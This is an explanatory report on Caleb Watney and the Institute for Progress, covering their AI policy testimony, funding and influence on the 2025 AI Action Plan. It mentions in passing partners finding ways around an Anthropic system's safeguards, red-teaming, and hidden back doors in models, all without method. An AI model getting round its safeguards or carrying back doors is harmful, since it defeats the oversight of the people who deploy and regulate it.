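# Caleb Watney and the Institute for Progress: work with Congress and the White House on AI policy

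## Who is Caleb Watney, and how does his institute reach both parties?

Caleb Watney is an American policy analyst who co-founded the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, and ran it with Alec Stapp from 2022 until the summer of 2026. IFP's staff write proposals on science, technology, immigration and construction, and try to persuade Congress and federal agencies to adopt them. The institute calls itself non-partisan.

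Watney testified to the House of Representatives about AI in October 2023. In March 2025 IFP sent the White House a long comment for the AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's statement of AI policy, which was published that July. Watney also proposed "X-Labs", independent research organisations that the government would fund as a whole for several years instead of project by project. In May 2026 the National Science Foundation (NSF), a major federal funder of basic research, began a $1.5 billion programme with the same name and main features. Credit for any of this is hard to assign, because Watney's colleagues wrote much of what IFP publishes and agencies sometimes do what a think tank wanted for their own reasons.

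Watney no longer works at the Institute for Progress (IFP). In July 2026 he became the first managing director of public policy at Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder that backed IFP early on. He now oversees its work on US AI policy, its government relations and a fund for "abundance and growth", according to Coefficient Giving's *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026).

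### From Mercatus to the Institute for Progress

Watney came to technology policy through free-market economics. He took a master's degree at George Mason University in Virginia and was a fellow at its Mercatus Center, which generally argues for lighter regulation, from 2015 to 2017, according to the Mercatus Center's *Caleb Watney*. He then covered driverless cars, AI, drones and medical technology at the R Street Institute, which also tends to favor lighter regulation. Cato Unbound's *Caleb Watney* describes his job there as meeting policymakers, filing comments on regulations and writing op-eds. He later built his own institute around much the same work. He had also been a policy research consultant for Uber.

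He then moved to a think tank close to centrist Democrats, the Progressive Policy Institute (PPI), as its director of innovation policy. In 2020 PPI launched the Innovation Frontier Project under Watney, Stapp and PPI's chief economic strategist, Michael Mandel. They planned to commission at least 20 research reports, according to a year-end letter from PPI's president, Marshall's *2020* (2020). AI was one of the project's topics, along with biotech, 5G and 6G networks, digital manufacturing and competition policy.

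Like Watney, Stapp studied economics at George Mason and held a Mercatus fellowship, and he worked at the Niskanen Center and the International Center for Law and Economics before PPI, according to the Institute for Progress' *Alec Stapp*. So both founders had contacts on the free-market right and in the Democratic centre before they started the institute.

Watney and Stapp decided to start the Institute for Progress (IFP) in the summer of 2021. Stapp told the commentator Richard Hanania in an interview that they had felt a growing appetite in Washington for new institutions, and that many people were keen to fund them. They launched IFP publicly in January 2022 with a joint essay, "Progress is a policy choice". It began with metascience (the study of how science is funded and organised), biosecurity and immigration. Stapp said these were only starting areas, as the long-run plan was a general-purpose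 think tank.

IFP had 14 employees in 2023, according to *Institute for Progress*, its page on Cause IQ, a database built on non-profits' tax filings. By May 2026 it was a "35-person team", according to its monthly newsletter, *IFP Update* (2026). Its *Team* page lists five subjects: metascience, high-skilled immigration, biotechnology, infrastructure and emerging technology. AI falls mostly under emerging technology. Its home page, *A think tank for accelerating scientific, technological, and industrial progress*, gives its aim as "pragmatic policy reforms" that produce discoveries, attract talent and expand the country's capacity to build.

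Watney's share of the AI work is less clear than his title suggests. Coefficient Giving says he manages IFP's work on metascience, immigration and AI. An earlier Federalist Society biography, *Caleb Watney*, mentions only metascience and immigration, and IFP lists Tim Fist as its director of emerging technology policy. IFP's AI papers are therefore best credited to the institute unless Watney's name is on them.

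### How a think tank gets a hearing

IFP measures itself by "counterfactual policy impact", its term for policy changes that would not have happened without its work. Watney discussed the idea on ChinaTalk, a podcast and newsletter, with Max Bodach of the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank on the right. They contrasted it with the "white paper mill", which treats publishing papers as the goal. They also argued that the person who wrote a brief should be the one to present it and argue for it on Capitol Hill. This lets congressional aides get technical questions answered on the spot, but it also means that the analyst who produces an IFP estimate may be using it to campaign for a policy.

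Invited testimony is the most visible way to influence Congress. A committee picks a witness, who submits a written statement and answers members' questions in public. Watney testified in October 2023, which is the clearest case of him seeking influence in his own name.

Anyone can advise an agency by answering a request for information (RFI), a notice the agency may publish while it is still working out a policy. IFP answered the RFI on the AI Action Plan with a comment dated March 15, 2025. In it, the Institute for Progress (2025) made recommendations in six areas, from data centres to export controls, and stated that the government could reuse the contents "without attribution". Officials could therefore copy a paragraph into the final plan without crediting IFP, which makes the comment's influence hard to trace.

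A formal rulemaking leaves more of a public record, because the agency must respond to significant comments before it finishes a rule. IFP used that procedure in the spring of 2026, when the Labor Department proposed new minimum wages for workers on H-1B visas, the main visa for skilled foreign employees. Connor O'Brien and Jeremy Neufeld of IFP argued for basing each wage floor on the worker's education and experience rather than the employer's job classification, which the department used. They estimated that the department's version would let about one in six H-1B visas go to workers paid less than comparable Americans. Their colleagues then built a website displaying every public comment on the rule, according to the June issue of the Institute for Progress' *IFP Update* (2026).

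IFP aims its memos for immediate use at bills already moving through Congress. One example, unrelated to AI, is the 2026 housing bill. Its Section 901 restricted large investors from buying single-family homes and would have made builders of homes for rent sell them within seven years. In April, a report by IFP's Will Poff-Webster and Reed Schwartz, listed in the Institute for Progress' April *IFP Update* (2026), examined how this could affect the supply of new housing. In May, IFP published a to-do list for Congress that included amending the section, and the House moved to remove the requirement to sell. The bill became law in July with an exception for build-to-rent homes. IFP said in its July *IFP Update* (2026) that it had "successfully argued for a more pro-supply package". The timing is consistent with that claim, but homebuilders and investors also had strong reasons to press for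 the same change, so the dates alone are not enough to tell whose arguments persuaded Congress.

Think tanks can also work inside an agency's processes. Watney cited a research partnership between IFP and the NSF in his 2023 testimony, and IFP says it gives technical assistance to federal agencies more broadly. This access helps because officials are easier to persuade of a proposal for running a grant programme if they have already tried something with its author.

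The remaining direct route is the private briefing, which leaves little public record. IFP says that it gives "educational briefings on Capitol Hill" but names no offices, dates or topics. Giving Green's *Institute for Progress*, a page by a climate funder that supports IFP, describes the briefings in almost the same words, so it is hardly independent confirmation. Congress is exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, the law that lets outsiders request federal agencies' records, and its members need not publish whom their aides meet. Much of IFP's persuasion happens in these meetings, so an account based on published documents will miss successes and failures there.

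### When other people use the numbers

People outside IFP also use its figures. David Feith, a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute and a former National Security Council official, testified on AI competition with China before the Senate Banking Committee on June 11, 2026. He wanted Congress to tighten controls on exports of advanced chips. *AI and the American Dream* (Feith, 2026) uses IFP's estimate that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, would produce only about 1 to 2% as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026.

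The estimate converts different chips into a common unit, the computing power of one Nvidia B300. IFP put US production for 2026 at about 6.89 million of these units and Huawei's at 62,000 to 160,000, or 0.9 to 2.3% of the US total. Feith used the gap to argue that computing power is China's main weak point in AI. Feith also recommended a package of bills, including the Chip Security Act, which would require chipmakers to build in measures against smuggling.

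The figure forecasts one company's production and does not measure how much computing power China has. Feith's statement also cited an outside estimate that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's total. A few months earlier, Fist had given The New York Times a similar but separate comparison, that Chinese companies would make about 2% as many AI chips as foreign firms, according to the Institute for Progress' *IFP Update* (2026) for February.

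A former Trump official chose IFP's numbers to support his case before a Senate committee. That is decent evidence that people on the right consider the institute credible. It is unknown whether any senator changed position as a result.

### Standing with both parties

IFP works across party lines largely through its choice of subjects. It looks for issues that are important, tractable and neglected. Its own example contrasts pushing for comprehensive immigration reform in Congress with clarifying what the executive branch can already do with underused visas. Both parties have failed for decades to achieve comprehensive reform, but the visa question is dull enough that neither has a fixed position on it. On ChinaTalk, the shorthand was that IFP "pulls the rope sideways", while FAI builds a big tent on the right.

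IFP's framing also helps it reach both parties. In an essay introduced on his American Affairs page, Alec Stapp placed himself among those who worry about state capacity, the ability of government to accomplish its policy goals. Democrats who want public programmes to work can accept that language, as can Republicans who think the bureaucracy is broken. "Abundance", the case for making it easier to build housing, energy and transport, appeals mainly to the centre-left, and IFP has published a *Transit Abundance Playbook*. Competition with China appeals to readers on the right, and in October 2026 IFP published a report titled *How to Increase America's AI Lead Over China*.

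This approach is harder to sustain on immigration. When the administration moved to change H-1B rules in 2025, Neufeld and a colleague wrote in City Journal, a conservative magazine, that the changes would defeat the administration's own goals, and he discussed immigration policy less formally on a New York Times podcast, according to the Institute for Progress' *IFP Update* (2025) for September. In May 2026 he went further and provided an estimate for a bill by two Republicans, Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Glenn Grothman. The bill would end a payroll-tax exemption for Optional Practical Training (OPT), which lets foreign students work in the US after they graduate. IFP had estimated that this would raise $27–36 billion over a decade, and the sponsors' announcement quoted Neufeld saying that the bill would bring "fairness to the OPT program". But in October 2026 IFP attacked a proposed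 $100,000 government fee on the version of OPT for science and engineering graduates, saying it would devastate a vital source of talent.

Those positions are compatible, since taxing a programme like other employment is different from pricing people out of it. They also show that IFP can't always avoid partisan fights. Once a president makes skilled visas a central political issue, no position on them is neutral, and IFP has openly opposed the administration.

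Partners on the right give the institute some political cover, because joint authorship lets a Republican office take up an idea without treating it as a Democratic one. In 2025 IFP joined right-leaning groups in writing a techno-industrial policy playbook, a set of proposals for rebuilding American industry and technology. FAI is its steadiest ally. Zachary Graves of FAI sits on IFP's board, alongside Dan Correa of the Federation of American Scientists and Tamara Winter of Stripe Press. In June 2026 IFP and FAI organised an open letter urging Congress to require screening of commercial DNA orders, so that nobody can buy the ingredients of a bioweapon by post. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed it. Joint authorship probably also steers IFP towards proposals its partners can accept.

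IFP also gains credibility by hiring people who have worked in government. Jenn Gustetic came from NASA in 2026 to direct its work on metascience and research policy, and Adam Kroetsch spent a decade at the Food and Drug Administration before joining. IFP publishes a newsletter by people who ran the CHIPS programme, the Biden-era subsidies for semiconductor factories.

IFP also has ties to the progress movement, a loose network of writers, founders and researchers who study what makes technology and living standards advance and want more of it. It co-hosts the movement's main conference with the Roots of Progress Institute. Crawford's *2025 in review* (2025) notes that Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, spoke at the 2025 conference, and that Dean Ball, a fellow of the Roots of Progress Institute, helped draft the AI Action Plan. Ball's fellowship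 was with Crawford's institute and not with IFP, so the connection shows that he and IFP share a social circle but not that IFP influenced the plan's text.

### Who pays for it

IFP names the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, Arnold Ventures, the Smith Richardson Foundation and Open Philanthropy among its funders. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, according to InfluenceWatch, a website on advocacy groups and their donors. IFP says it takes no money from corporations or foreign governments, and that the "vast majority" of its support is not tied to particular projects. It does not say how much each funder gives.

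By July 2022, IFP had received $1.6 million from Open Philanthropy and $480,000 from the Future Fund, according to *Institute for Progress*, a reference entry on the EA Forum. The forum is a discussion site for effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to wherever they will do the most good. The Future Fund was the charity of Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency founder whom a jury later convicted of fraud. Bankman-Fried also gave to IFP separately, as did Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe. Open Philanthropy's *Institute for Progress* entry on its grants site lists $2,215,000 for policy research.

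Cause IQ reports that IFP had revenue of $8.2 million and spending of $3.1 million in 2023. For 2024, Siviq, a similar database, reports revenue of just under $1.1 million and spending of $3.6 million. Large multi-year grants booked in a single year could explain the swing in revenue. They would also leave IFP exposed to the decisions of a few donors when the money runs low.

The natural objection from the left is that rich donors are buying influence over public policy that voters never gave them. IFP's refusal of corporate money only partly addresses this, because people who made their fortunes in technology can give as individuals. Untied funding addresses it better, because a donor who funds the institute as a whole cannot easily order a particular conclusion. However, an institute that wants a second grant still has reason to keep the donor happy.

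Conservatives are more likely to be suspicious of IFP's ties to effective altruism, which many of them associate with exaggerated fears about AI and a wish to regulate it. Cause IQ lists "Institute for Progress and Altruism" as another name for the organisation, and the test of whether a cause is important, tractable and neglected is standard among effective altruists. Early descriptions of IFP's mission included "safeguarding humanity's future", a phrase missing from the aims on its current home page. However, Open Philanthropy filed its grant to IFP under innovation policy rather than its separate heading for risks from advanced AI, and IFP spends much of its effort on getting things built faster, including data centres.

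Watney now leads Coefficient Giving's grantmaking on US AI policy, the field his old institute works in, which makes the question of independence more pressing. Coefficient Giving praised IFP's "incredible track record of counterfactual policy impact" when it hired him, but it was judging an organisation it had funded and a man it had just recruited. He will work with Matt Clancy, who runs the abundance fund and whom Coefficient Giving describes as his former IFP colleague. Clancy also launched a video course for IFP that same month.

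## What did Watney tell Congress about AI in 2023?

Watney told Congress that the federal government should fund the AI research that companies neglect, especially work that makes models more secure and easier to understand. He testified on October 18, 2023, at a joint hearing on managing the risks of AI held by two subcommittees of the House Science Committee. Republicans Jay Obernolte of California and Mike Collins of Georgia chaired the subcommittees.

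The House Science Committee's *Balancing Knowledge and Governance* (2023) lists three other witnesses: Elham Tabassi of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the linguist Emily Bender, and Michael Kratsios, then a managing director at the AI company Scale AI. Kratsios, who later co-wrote the AI Action Plan, probably heard Watney's case in person, though that is no evidence that it persuaded him.

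The committee's Republican leadership was wary of quick regulation. In his opening statement, Chairman Frank Lucas (2023) warned against regulating before Congress knew what tools and resources it would take, and called the White House's approach haphazard. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that Kratsios wanted agencies to carry out existing laws and orders before Congress added more. Watney's proposals suited that audience because members could support more research without first agreeing on what to regulate.

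### The case for public money

Watney (2023) argued in *Where Can Federal AI R&D Funding Go the Furthest?* that what AI funding buys matters more than the total. He was answering his own opening question of why taxpayers should add to the hundreds of billions of dollars that companies around the world were already spending on AI. He said companies naturally put more effort into commercial applications than into a general understanding of how models make decisions. They also publicise the tests on which their own models do well, which leaves buyers and officials without a common way to compare models. As a result, the abilities of AI models had grown much faster than their security, fairness, interpretability (how well people understand their inner workings) and robustness (how reliably they behave in unfamiliar or hostile conditions).

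He called these gaps market failures, the economist's term for cases where private incentives produce too little of something society values. For example, a company that works out how models reason pays for the research, but its competitors and the public share the benefits.

Watney then argued that public research money can change a technology's direction. His precedents included the early internet, the Human Genome Project and clean energy. The government could not match private spending, so his plan depended on choosing neglected subjects. At a later hearing, the committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, put the National Science Foundation's AI research at about $750 million a year, well under 1% of the private total Watney cited. Clean energy is also a weaker precedent than it looks, because governments subsidised and mandated the installation of solar panels as well as paying for research.

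Watney concluded from this that "governance is downstream of technological feasibility". Regulators can only set standards that the technology can meet, so research done now will give them more options later. He accepted that hard tradeoffs would remain, such as between privacy and transparency, but thought better technology would make them less severe.

### Four research priorities

Watney's first priority was interpretability, and he wanted an effort on the scale of the Human Genome Project, which sequenced human DNA between 1990 and 2003. He admitted the analogy was imperfect, and he gave no budget, lead agency or deadline. The genome was also an easier target in one respect, because it was finite and did not change. Developers replace AI models every few months, and researchers have not agreed on what a complete explanation of a model would contain.

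IFP's Tim Fist repeated the idea to the same committee a year and a half later and gave more detail on how to pay for it. Fist (2025) suggested using defence money, because the armed forces need to trust their own models and understand their adversaries'. He also proposed prizes and advance commitments to buy successful techniques, and credited these methods for the speed of the American COVID vaccine programme. The AI Action Plan, published three months later, included an interpretability programme.

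Defensive cybersecurity came second. Watney worried about theft of a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, since anyone who copies them has the model. He cited an interview in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded that a determined state could steal his company's weights. Watney wanted federal research into confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted or shielded inside the hardware even while a computer is working on it. A thief would then need physical access to the machines. But the technique was immature and slowed computers considerably. By 2025 chips with such features were on sale, but Fist warned that attackers with physical access could still defeat them, or extract secrets by measuring a chip's electromagnetic emissions. He proposed that the Department of Energy pilot highly secure AI data centres.

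Watney also feared that small groups could use AI to paralyse hospitals or regional power grids. He proposed funding defensive tools, including AI that finds and repairs software flaws.

Watney proposed basing benchmarks, the standard tests used to compare models, on NIST's Face Recognition Vendor Test. NIST runs companies' face-recognition software on the same images and publishes the results, which gives each company a reason to improve. Watney thought a similar public leaderboard would work especially well for measuring bias and inaccuracy. Chatbots are harder to score than face-recognition software because experts may disagree about whether an answer is biased, whereas whether two photographs show the same person is a matter of fact. He also wanted tests of open-ended, real-world work to supplement the multiple-choice questions that models were quickly mastering.

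Watney hoped shared measurements would give policymakers a common set of facts. CAISI, the federal body that tests AI models, now publishes evaluations, but the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) found no public record of how agencies use them in decisions.

The fourth priority was privacy-preserving machine learning, which lets developers train models without seeing people's sensitive data. Watney named four approaches:

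- Differential privacy adds measured random noise, so that the results barely change whether or not the data includes a particular person.
- Homomorphic encryption performs calculations on data that stays encrypted throughout, at a high cost in computing power.
- Federated learning trains one model across many devices while each device keeps its own data.
- Model assurance lets a developer or auditor prove a claim about a model, for instance that its training data left out someone's records.

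The committee needed little persuading to support privacy-enhancing research. In her opening statement, the Democrat Haley Stevens noted that her bill on the subject had passed the committee a few months earlier (Stevens, 2023). A later federal programme on such research would therefore be weak evidence of Watney's influence.

### How the government should spend it

Watney then discussed how agencies could fund this work. He backed the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a shared supply of computing power, data and models for researchers. He argued that without it, academics would lack the equipment to contribute much. He also wanted research into how companies could share models with outside evaluators, which would require deciding who would get access, who would pay, and whether evaluators needed the underlying model or the public version.

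Other proposals relied on companies' money and expertise. OpenAI had recently offered $1 million in grants for defensive cybersecurity, which Watney considered far too little to shape the field. He suggested that the NSF recruit other funders to increase the amount. He also wanted more technical experts from industry on the panels that review grant applications. They could spot unworkable proposals, but they might favour research useful to their employers, a bias that public funding was supposed to correct.

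He also asked agencies to build up understaffed research fields. He wanted them to follow the example of a recent event at the hacker conference DEF CON where people practised "red-teaming", which means deliberately trying to make AI systems misbehave.

His last request was about other transaction authority, a legal power that lets agencies sign flexible agreements outside the normal grant and contract rules. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 had given it to the NSF and NIST. Watney said agencies often hesitated to use such powers creatively unless Congress pushed them, and he asked the committee to press them, which it could do without passing a new law.

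### What the testimony left out

Watney did not discuss making developers liable for harm, requiring licences for powerful models or compelling companies to test them before release. These ideas were being debated at the time, and five months earlier OpenAI's Sam Altman had told a Senate panel that he favoured a licensing agency. Watney left them out largely because he was testifying to the House Science Committee, which mainly oversees civilian research and has little say over liability law. His silence does not show that he opposed such rules.

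But Watney made his claim about governance and feasibility in general terms, and it fits some kinds of rules better than others. It works well for mandatory testing, because a government cannot require a useful test that nobody has invented. It works less well for liability, because a court can order a company to pay for damage even if nobody understands how the product that caused it works internally.

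Rules can also push technology forward. In 1970 Congress required deep cuts in car exhaust that manufacturers did not yet know how to achieve, and within a few years most new American cars had catalytic converters.

An episode from June 2026 supports both sides. According to the Wilson Center, the administration temporarily restricted non-Americans' access to Anthropic's newest system after the company's partners reported ways around its safeguards. Officials acted without waiting for better technology. But stronger safeguards might have made such a blunt measure unnecessary, which is close to what Watney argued.

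IFP later explained its caution about testing. Fist told the committee that checks before release were probably not enough to stop dangerous abilities from spreading, since developers elsewhere would soon publish models that had them. He preferred "pre-deployment hardening", in which companies warn the government about new risks and use their models to fix vulnerable software before release. This is a good argument against relying on tests alone, but hardening also requires early testing, because a company has to test its model to know what to warn about.

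### Is there still a market failure?

Private companies were already doing interpretability research in 2023, and the early progress Watney mentioned came from a paper by Anthropic researchers. He claimed that companies would do too little of this research, but neither he nor Fist gave figures for what companies spent on it. The argument rests on reasoning about incentives, so it is hard to prove or refute.

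Fist argued in his testimony that more reliable American models would win customers around the world. If so, companies already have a commercial reason to invest in reliability, which weakens the case for public funding. The case is stronger for benefits that no company can sell, such as an honest comparison between rival models, since each company would prefer a test that it wins.

Companies have good reason to use AI to patch their own products, but less reason to repair the free, open-source code that everyone depends on. Fist wanted a national effort that covered this shared code. He noted that AI models' success rates in hacking exercises had risen from 5% in 2023 to over 30% in 2024. Models have improved greatly since. As AI gets better at finding flaws, they become cheaper to repair but more dangerous to leave in place.

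In January 2026 the Institute for Progress reported that more than $25 billion was flowing from funders such as the OpenAI Foundation into AI for science and "AI resilience", its term for helping society withstand AI's risks. The money fits Watney's diagnosis, since donors have little reason to pay for work that companies already do well, but it weakens his conclusion that the government must fill the gap. The total combines interpretability and security with ordinary scientific research, so it is unclear how much will go to either.

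### What Congress did next

The House Science Committee continued to favour research and measurement over binding rules. In September 2024 it approved a package of AI bills, according to Tech Policy Press' *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space and Technology Committee*. One would have created a centre to evaluate the robustness and safety of AI systems. Another directed NIST to catalogue how developers communicate their systems' characteristics, including security and transparency. Both resemble Watney's request for better evaluations, but the committee deals mainly with research agencies, so it might well have written similar bills without him.

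Obernolte later chaired a bipartisan House task force on AI, which published its final report in December 2024 with 66 findings and 89 recommendations. *Kratsios Calls on Congress to Back Federal AI Strategy* (McKenzie, 2026) quotes him saying that many of these matched the AI Action Plan. He gave three examples: computing power for researchers, AI education in schools, and better evaluations. Watney had asked for the first and last in front of Obernolte 14 months before the report, but he acknowledged in 2023 that the committee was already considering NAIRR.

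It is also hard to credit Watney for NAIRR because the National AI Initiative Act of 2020 had already set up a task force to plan it. Twelve days after he testified, President Biden signed an executive order directing the NSF to start a pilot, too soon for the hearing to be a likely cause. The pilot opened in January 2024 and continued after President Trump repealed the order a year later.

Until a law establishes NAIRR, a future administration can shrink or close it much more easily. According to Hendrix and Lennett's *Transcript* (2025), Obernolte told an April 2025 hearing that he and colleagues had reintroduced the CREATE AI Act, which would establish NAIRR by statute. In January 2026, McKenzie still mentioned his effort only as legislation he had introduced.

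NAIRR has since grown. By August 2026, it had supported more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students across all 50 states, with resources from 13 federal agencies and 28 private contributors, according to the Wilson Center. The private contributions resemble the co-funding Watney wanted. But the figures don't include how much computing power each team received, so they aren't enough to tell whether academics can now study the largest models.

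Watney's approach also relied on well-funded research agencies. McKenzie reported that the administration had proposed cutting NIST's 2026 budget by 28%, although Congress was on course to keep it roughly level.

### IFP's later appearances

The House Science Committee's page for the 2023 hearing has a video but no printed transcript, and MeriTalk's report does not mention Watney. The Government Publishing Office publishes the official records of House hearings, including members' questions and witnesses' answers. Watney does not appear to have testified to Congress again, but at least two of his colleagues have.

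Fist testified on April 8, 2025, at a hearing Obernolte chaired about the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, Watney's former employer, was also a witness. Fist reused much of Watney's 2023 argument. Watney had listed robustness, interpretability, fairness and security as the areas that lagged, and Fist's list was the same except that "verification" replaced "fairness". Fist also put more weight on competition with China and military uses of AI, and less on public concern about bias. The research agenda had hardly changed, but IFP was now presenting it to a Republican Congress and White House.

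Jeremy Neufeld testified about skilled immigration on March 18, 2026, to the Joint Economic Committee, whose members come from both chambers. He appeared alongside witnesses from the Aspen Institute, the Manhattan Institute and the American Action Forum (Joint Economic Committee, *Keeping Our Promises*, 2026). Neufeld argued that the United States, with only 4% of the world's population, could no longer take for granted its ability to attract the best minds born elsewhere (Neufeld, 2026).

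## What did IFP ask of the 2025 AI Action Plan, and what was taken up?

IFP made twelve recommendations for the AI Action Plan. The final plan adopts one in full, a national-security mission for the government's AI testing body. It adopts parts of six others and leaves out five, including everything IFP proposed on immigration.

The Institute for Progress filed its comment on March 15, 2025, without naming individual authors, so it is unclear how much Watney wrote. In the section on research, the institute cites his 2023 testimony and makes the same case for public funding.

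### Fast permits in return for security

The comment's most ambitious idea was "Special Compute Zones", regions where companies could quickly build AI data centres drawing at least 5 gigawatts, about the output of five large nuclear reactors. IFP suggested putting the zones on federal land, at retired coal sites and in areas with nuclear plants. Companies can train AI models far from users, so they can build these data centres wherever there is power.

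An "AI Infrastructure Czar" would coordinate the work. Agencies would use national-security exemptions from environmental law and adopt each other's "categorical exclusions", which let low-impact projects skip a full environmental review. The government would also use the Defense Production Act to move data centres up the queue for scarce gas turbines and transformers.

In return, companies would have to protect their models against foreign governments' hackers. IFP argued that developers were racing each other, so any company that spent enough on security to stop China's best hackers risked falling behind. Fast permits would make the spending worthwhile. But if the government speeds up construction for everyone, it has little left to offer companies in exchange for better security.

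### Open models and research

IFP also wanted American open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, to stay ahead of Chinese ones. It counted about 30 million downloads of Meta's models in the previous month on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, against 15 million for DeepSeek's. It admitted that helping only American models is hard, because users can easily switch between models and foreign developers can also use public datasets. So it proposed prizes open only to Americans, and free hosting of American models on NAIRR, the shared federal computing programme.

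One prize IFP proposed would reward reliable general-purpose models whose makers could prove the models had no back doors, which are hidden flaws that change how a model behaves. IFP wrote in the same comment that nobody had a reliable way to detect back doors, so the prize might have gone unclaimed for years. That would have cost the government little, since it pays only when someone wins.

IFP proposed four research projects. The first was the large interpretability effort Watney had called for in 2023, this time to be run by defence agencies. In another, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would run a contest for enclosures that protect AI chips from tampering without slowing them down.

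The third project was formal verification, which means proving mathematically that software does what its specification requires. IFP noted that verifying seL4, the small core of an operating system, took five years, and hoped AI would make the method cheap enough for critical infrastructure. Many old systems are hard to verify because they have no precise specification to check the code against. IFP therefore wanted the government to pay for datasets that match old code to specifications and proofs.

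Finally, IFP asked the Department of Defense to build and run a pilot data centre at "Security Level 4". The RAND Corporation, a research institute, defines this as enough protection to stop routine attacks by the most capable state hackers. IFP said no AI training centre had reached that level.

### Testing, talent and export controls

IFP wanted the AI Safety Institute (AISI) to focus on national security. AISI staff would study American and foreign models, including unreleased ones, and report to senior officials when asked. IFP feared that without direction from the White House, AISI would drift towards writing general guidelines. The comment also listed a dozen measures to attract and keep foreign AI talent.

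The last three recommendations concerned exports of AI chips, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls. IFP thought broad bans hurt American chipmakers and did nothing about chips that smugglers had already moved. It preferred "conditional" controls, under which BIS would exempt chips with features such as location tracking whenever it tightened the rules. This would give companies a reason to build such chips.

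IFP wanted to start with an exception that let a foreign company buy up to 1,700 advanced chips without a licence. It calculated that smugglers could use the exception to obtain 100,000 chips by setting up 60 shell companies. Under IFP's proposal, BIS would lower the limit in countries with suspected smuggling, but let buyers there purchase up to 1,700 chips if the chips could report their location. The version on IFP's website cites as a precedent BIS's 2016 decision to relax its rules on sending sensitive data abroad for companies that encrypted it well enough. All the major American cloud providers now offer encryption to that standard.

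IFP also wanted to restrict the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. The H20 is worse than Nvidia's H100 for training models but about 20% faster at running them, because it has better memory. IFP argued that speed at running models mattered more than it used to, since newer models do more computing while they answer and also produce training data for their successors. It suggested a limit of 2 terabytes per second on memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read its memory. The H20's bandwidth was 4 terabytes per second, compared with 1.6 for the best Chinese chip.

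IFP also wanted more money for BIS, noting that the extra $32 million the bureau had requested was a quarter of the price of one F-35 fighter. It said Congress could also let BIS charge for some licences and use part of its fines to reward whistleblowers.

### What the plan adopted

The table compares IFP's requests with the plan's text, as reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an unofficial copy in a database of AI policies. "Full" means the plan includes the main action IFP wanted, and "partial" means it includes part of that action or a weaker version.

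| IFP's recommendation | The plan's text | Uptake |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Special Compute Zones | Federal land for data centres, new categorical exclusions and faster permits; no zones, czar or duty to protect models from theft | Partial |
| 2. Prizes for open models | Support for open models, but no prizes | None |
| 3. Free hosting of American open models on NAIRR | Wider access to computing, models and data through NAIRR; no free hosting | Partial |
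| 4. Interpretability "grand challenge" | A DARPA-led programme on interpretability, control and robustness; no stated scale or prizes | Partial |
| 5. Hardware security research | New standards for high-security AI data centres; no work on tamper-resistant chips | Partial |
| 6. Formally verified software | Other cybersecurity measures only | None |
| 7. Highly secure pilot data centre | Standards for secure military and intelligence data centres; no pilot | Partial |
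| 8. National-security mission for AISI | Its successor, CAISI, to test American and foreign models for national-security risks | Full |
| 9. Foreign AI talent | No immigration measure | None |
| 10. Conditional export controls | Agencies to explore location checks on chips; no looser rules in return | Partial |
| 11. Controls on inference chips | New controls on parts for chipmaking equipment, but none on these chips | None |
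| 12. More money for BIS | More monitoring of exported chips, but no new money, fees or rewards | None |

Some of these grades are debatable. Interpretability is close to "full", and a stricter reader might give hosting and hardware security "none". The immigration grade is hard to dispute, because the plan asks agencies to recruit leading AI researchers but contains nothing on visas or green cards.

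The plan also drops the central bargain of the Special Compute Zones, under which companies would guard their models in return for land and faster permits. It still offers the land and permits, but its main security condition for this construction is that the infrastructure must be free of technology from foreign adversaries.

Dean Ball, the White House adviser who drafted most of the plan, told IFP's newsletter Statecraft (*How to Write the AI Action Plan*) that he wanted to "turn down the volume" on using federal land for data centres because he didn't think a shortage of land was holding companies back. He also worried that people would see it as a public sacrifice for the benefit of billionaires. He was more comfortable with the version IFP's Tim Fist proposed, which tied leases to cybersecurity guarantees, but feared that a federal landlord could put anything it liked in a lease.

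IFP replied in a note added to the transcript that the advantage of federal land was having a single authority in charge of approvals. The exchange is good evidence that the plan's main drafter knew IFP's proposal, and it shows that he rejected much of it.

### What the government has done since

The most thorough public check comes from the Wilson Center, which audited the plan as of August 27, 2026. Of the plan's 103 recommendations, the administration had completed seven, partly implemented 54 and was working on nine. The Wilson Center could not verify the other 33 from public information, and some of those may involve secret work. "Completed" means only that an agency produced a public output, such as a document or programme. Ball's own estimate, in The Cognitive Revolution's June 2026 podcast interview *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, was that the plan was "30 to 40% done".

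**Model testing.** The Commerce Department turned AISI into CAISI in June 2025, after IFP's comment but before the plan. CAISI has since published evaluations of two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, and a preliminary study, with its British counterpart, of the hacking abilities of a third, Kimi K3. In June 2026 the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). That would fit IFP's idea of a team that reports to officials, but not the public comparisons Watney had asked for in 2023.

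CAISI may also lose influence to the intelligence agencies. The Cognitive Revolution's notes on the interview describe a new voluntary programme, run mainly by those agencies, for testing models before release. The notes also list CAISI's "uncertain future" among the topics. The White House finalised its testing framework in August 2026 but had not released it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

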